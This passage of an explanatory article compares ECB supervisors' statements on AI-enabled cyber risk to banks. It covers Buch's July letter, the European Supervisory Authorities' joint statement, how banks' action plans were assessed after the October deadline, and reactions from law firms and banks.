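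In return, the ECB gave banks more time. It moved the annual IT Risk Questionnaire, in which banks report on their technology risks and controls, from September 2026 to February 2027. It was also willing to adjust inspections and the deadlines for less relevant repairs, case by case. American regulators had made a similar concession when they suspended cybersecurity examinations in the spring. The ECB would now get its usual yearly data five months late, just when it believed the risk was changing quickly, though the plans presumably made up for some of that.

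### The interview and the letter compared

| Subject | Elderson's interview, 13 May | Buch's letter, 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Mythos, with more capable models likely to follow | AI models in general, with no product named |
| How new it is | A game-changer | Known risks at much greater speed and scale |
| Abilities described | Finding and exploiting flaws, chaining them, reverse-engineering patches | Finding flaws and writing exploits |
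| Lack of access to Mythos | No excuse for inaction | Not mentioned |
| AI tools for defence | Use existing ones to search for flaws | Consider them, after weighing benefits and risks |
| Minor flaws | Fix right away | Not mentioned |
| Outside services | Plan for attacks on them | Check suppliers, amend contracts and rehearse failures |
| Learning from others | Authorities, and banks that have Mythos | Authorities, and secure exchanges between banks |
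| Who is responsible | Banks | Chiefly banks' management bodies |
| Deadline | None | 31 October for the plan |

The largest change is that Buch does not mention Mythos. She calls the development "a long-term shift in the threat landscape" and says it is not tied to any single tool. Elderson had moved towards this view in May, when he said that Mythos would not be the last of its kind, and further in June, when he spoke of a structural shift in the economics of cyber risk. By July it would have been odd to build a plan around one restricted model, since Fable 5 had just gone back on sale to the public. Other authorities moved in the same direction. In September *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, called frontier models as a class a game changer, much as Elderson had described Mythos. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, continued to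 name products, including Mythos, GPT-5.5 and Microsoft's MDASH, according to A&O Shearman.

Buch is also more restrained about what is new, writing that the models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but make existing ones materialise faster and more widely. The evidence on Mythos fits this well, since people could already do most of what it did, though more slowly. The wording also has a legal advantage. A bank might argue that existing rules did not cover a new kind of risk, but DORA already applies to old risks made worse, so the ECB does not have to wait for the EU to legislate.

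The letter leaves out the interview's points about minor flaws and chaining. Omitting both is consistent, because chaining was the best reason to worry about minor flaws. Still, of the points left out, chaining was the one most worth keeping. A bank that read only the letter would learn to rank its flaws by risk, but not that a low-ranked flaw may become dangerous when combined with others.

It is easier to understand why the letter doesn't mention access to Mythos. Pape points out that the letter also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, whose American parents had the model. Elderson had spoken to banks that lacked it. A letter to every bank had to suit both groups, and none of the suggested actions requires Mythos.

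Buch is more cautious than Elderson about using AI tools for defence. He had told banks to search harder for flaws with the tools they had. She suggests that AI tools could complement ordinary scanning "where appropriate", after a thorough assessment and under human supervision. She also asks banks to consider the risks of using such models themselves, which he had left out. The theft from Binance in October, in which the thieves hijacked one of the company's own AI tools, suggests that she was right to raise the matter. But caution can also delay repairs, because if a bank takes three months to approve a scanner, the flaws it would have found stay open three months longer.

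Some of the additions go well beyond the interview. Buch announces a separate letter on quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption banks use today, and says the move to stronger encryption "must start now". She also suggests that banks consider whether their wider risk limits, including their lending policies, still fit the new conditions. She doesn't explain the connection with lending, but presumably she was thinking of borrowers who couldn't repay because an attack had stopped their business. If banks took this seriously, a manufacturer with poor cybersecurity might one day pay more for its loans.

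Banks also got better guidance than before. Buch's second annex lists 13 documents, of which only two come from EU bodies and five are British. This suggests that much of the practical advice available by July came from outside the EU.

### The European Supervisory Authorities' joint statement

The ECB's letter went only to the largest banks. National supervisors oversee most small banks in the euro area day to day, and insurers and investment funds have their own supervisors. On 7 July the three European Supervisory Authorities supported the ESRB's warning and said they were working with national authorities to clarify what they expected of firms. They followed this with a joint statement (JC 2026 25), whose two main aims were stronger governance and consistent supervision (PwC, *EBA, EIOPA and ESMA call for enhanced governance and consistent supervision*, 2026). Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs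 urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported on 4 August that the authorities wanted both financial firms and supervisors to act quickly.

According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), the statement creates no new obligations. In it, the authorities ask all firms to set up, "without delay", a way of overseeing the risk of AI-assisted incidents, and to revise their risk limits. Most of the actions they suggest for preventing, detecting and managing attacks resemble the ECB's, including keeping a list of technology, patching sooner and using AI to watch for intruders. They go further than Buch in suggesting that firms scale up their search for vulnerabilities to match attackers who use AI, which is close to what Elderson had asked for in May. The authorities also want firms to test how they would cope if several systems failed at once.

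The part about suppliers may be the most useful. The authorities had begun talks with the critical suppliers they oversee under DORA, at first to learn how these companies identify and reduce the new risks. They will use the answers to plan later oversight. One conversation with a large cloud company could help a small bank more than anything in the bank's own plan, because the bank has little power to make the supplier patch faster. So far, though, the authorities had described only asking questions, not making demands. On 3 December Clancy reported that European authorities were under pressure to act on poor patching by big technology companies, which suggests that some people thought the talks had not achieved enough.

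### What happened after the deadline

Nine days after the deadline, Buch discussed the state of the banking sector with the Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the euro area. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for that meeting, confirms that the ECB had asked all banks under its supervision for plans and was "now assessing" them. It planned to identify areas for improvement and share good practices with the industry. Buch said much the same on 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The lack of results doesn't suggest a problem, since five weeks is a short time to compare more than a hundred plans.

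Nobody outside the ECB and the banks can tell whether the plans are any good. The ECB has not said whether every bank met the deadline, how many plans it found inadequate, or how much money the banks promised. The annual review, published on 19 November, doesn't show whether the plans are good either. Its poor results for technology risk appeared less than three weeks after the plans were due, so they almost certainly describe the banks as they were before the plans.

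No inspection resulting from a plan has become public either. The ECB's earlier programme for 2026 to 2028 already included inspections of cybersecurity and supplier risk under DORA, simulated attacks, and follow-up at banks with serious shortcomings, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. If the ECB inspects a bank in early 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell whether Mythos had anything to do with it. The ECB plans each bank's supervision around its priorities, which still include operational resilience, so the action plans may well influence which banks it visits first.

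Two figures from the autumn help show what the plans need to address. More than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision now use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI, so nearly all of them face risk from their own AI systems. EconoTimes reports, citing the ECB, that outside suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks. Regulators had traced a larger share of technology failures, a third, to suppliers, but that figure includes ordinary breakdowns and covers the whole financial sector. If four in five major cyber incidents at banks don't involve a supplier, most of the work still lies within the banks.

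### Reactions and the drive for simpler supervision

A&O Shearman called the letter "a material escalation of supervisory expectations" and told banks to treat compliance as an immediate priority. It expected BaFin and other national supervisors to make similar demands of smaller banks, and advised all banks to compare their defences with the six areas in the letter. It also took the letter to mean that supervisors want measures that work in practice, not just on paper. Linklaters was calmer, advising firms to update their controls in proportion to their business and be ready to explain to regulators what they are doing.

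"Escalation" is a fair word for the pressure on banks, which now had a date to meet and a supervisor who would read and compare what they wrote. It is less apt for the law, because the duties come from DORA and the specific measures are suggestions. (Law firms also sell help with such plans, which gives them some reason to stress the urgency.)

Banks seem to have said little in public about the letter. The clearest sign of a change in practice comes from HSBC, whose technology teams would set aside non-mandatory system changes amid warnings about AI and threats to encryption, EconoTimes reported on 4 December. HSBC is based in London, though the ECB supervises its euro-area subsidiary, and nothing indicates that it was responding to the ECB. But its decision addresses a problem that every bank faces after the letter. The people who test patches also test new features, so a bank that wants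 more patches without more accidents has to either hire testers or delay some features.

The letter also arrived while the ECB was trying to simplify supervision, a subject that took up much of Elderson's May interview. In its annual report on supervision for 2025, the ECB describes reforms meant to make its work more efficient and more focused on risk. Five days before she signed the letter, Buch told the European Parliament that reforms were needed "to reduce undue complexities in regulation and supervision" (Buch 2026, *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*). She also stressed that banks had to stay resilient in a complex risk environment.

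In principle the two aims are compatible, because risk-based supervision should demand more where the danger has grown and less elsewhere. The letter does some of both. It relies on a law that banks already had to follow, lets them choose their measures, and delays other work to make room.

The letter probably increased banks' workload, at least for a year. Suppose a bank's technology-risk staff need 200 working days for the plan and 100 for the questionnaire. Moving the questionnaire to February frees 100 days in the autumn, when they are writing the plan, but the letter still raises the total from 100 days to 300. In February they may also be answering the ECB's comments on the plan. Within about a month, banks had received a warning from the ESRB, six areas of work from the ECB and a further list of actions from the European Supervisory Authorities. These overlap a good deal, but each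 bank has to check where they differ.

This extra work is easier to defend than most because a bank needs a plan for patching and recovery whether or not a supervisor asks for one. The ECB could reduce the duplication by accepting the action plan in place of the parts of the questionnaire that overlap with it. It could also publish how many inspections and deadlines it had postponed under the letter's case-by-case offer, because that relief is much harder for banks to see than the work the ECB added in July.
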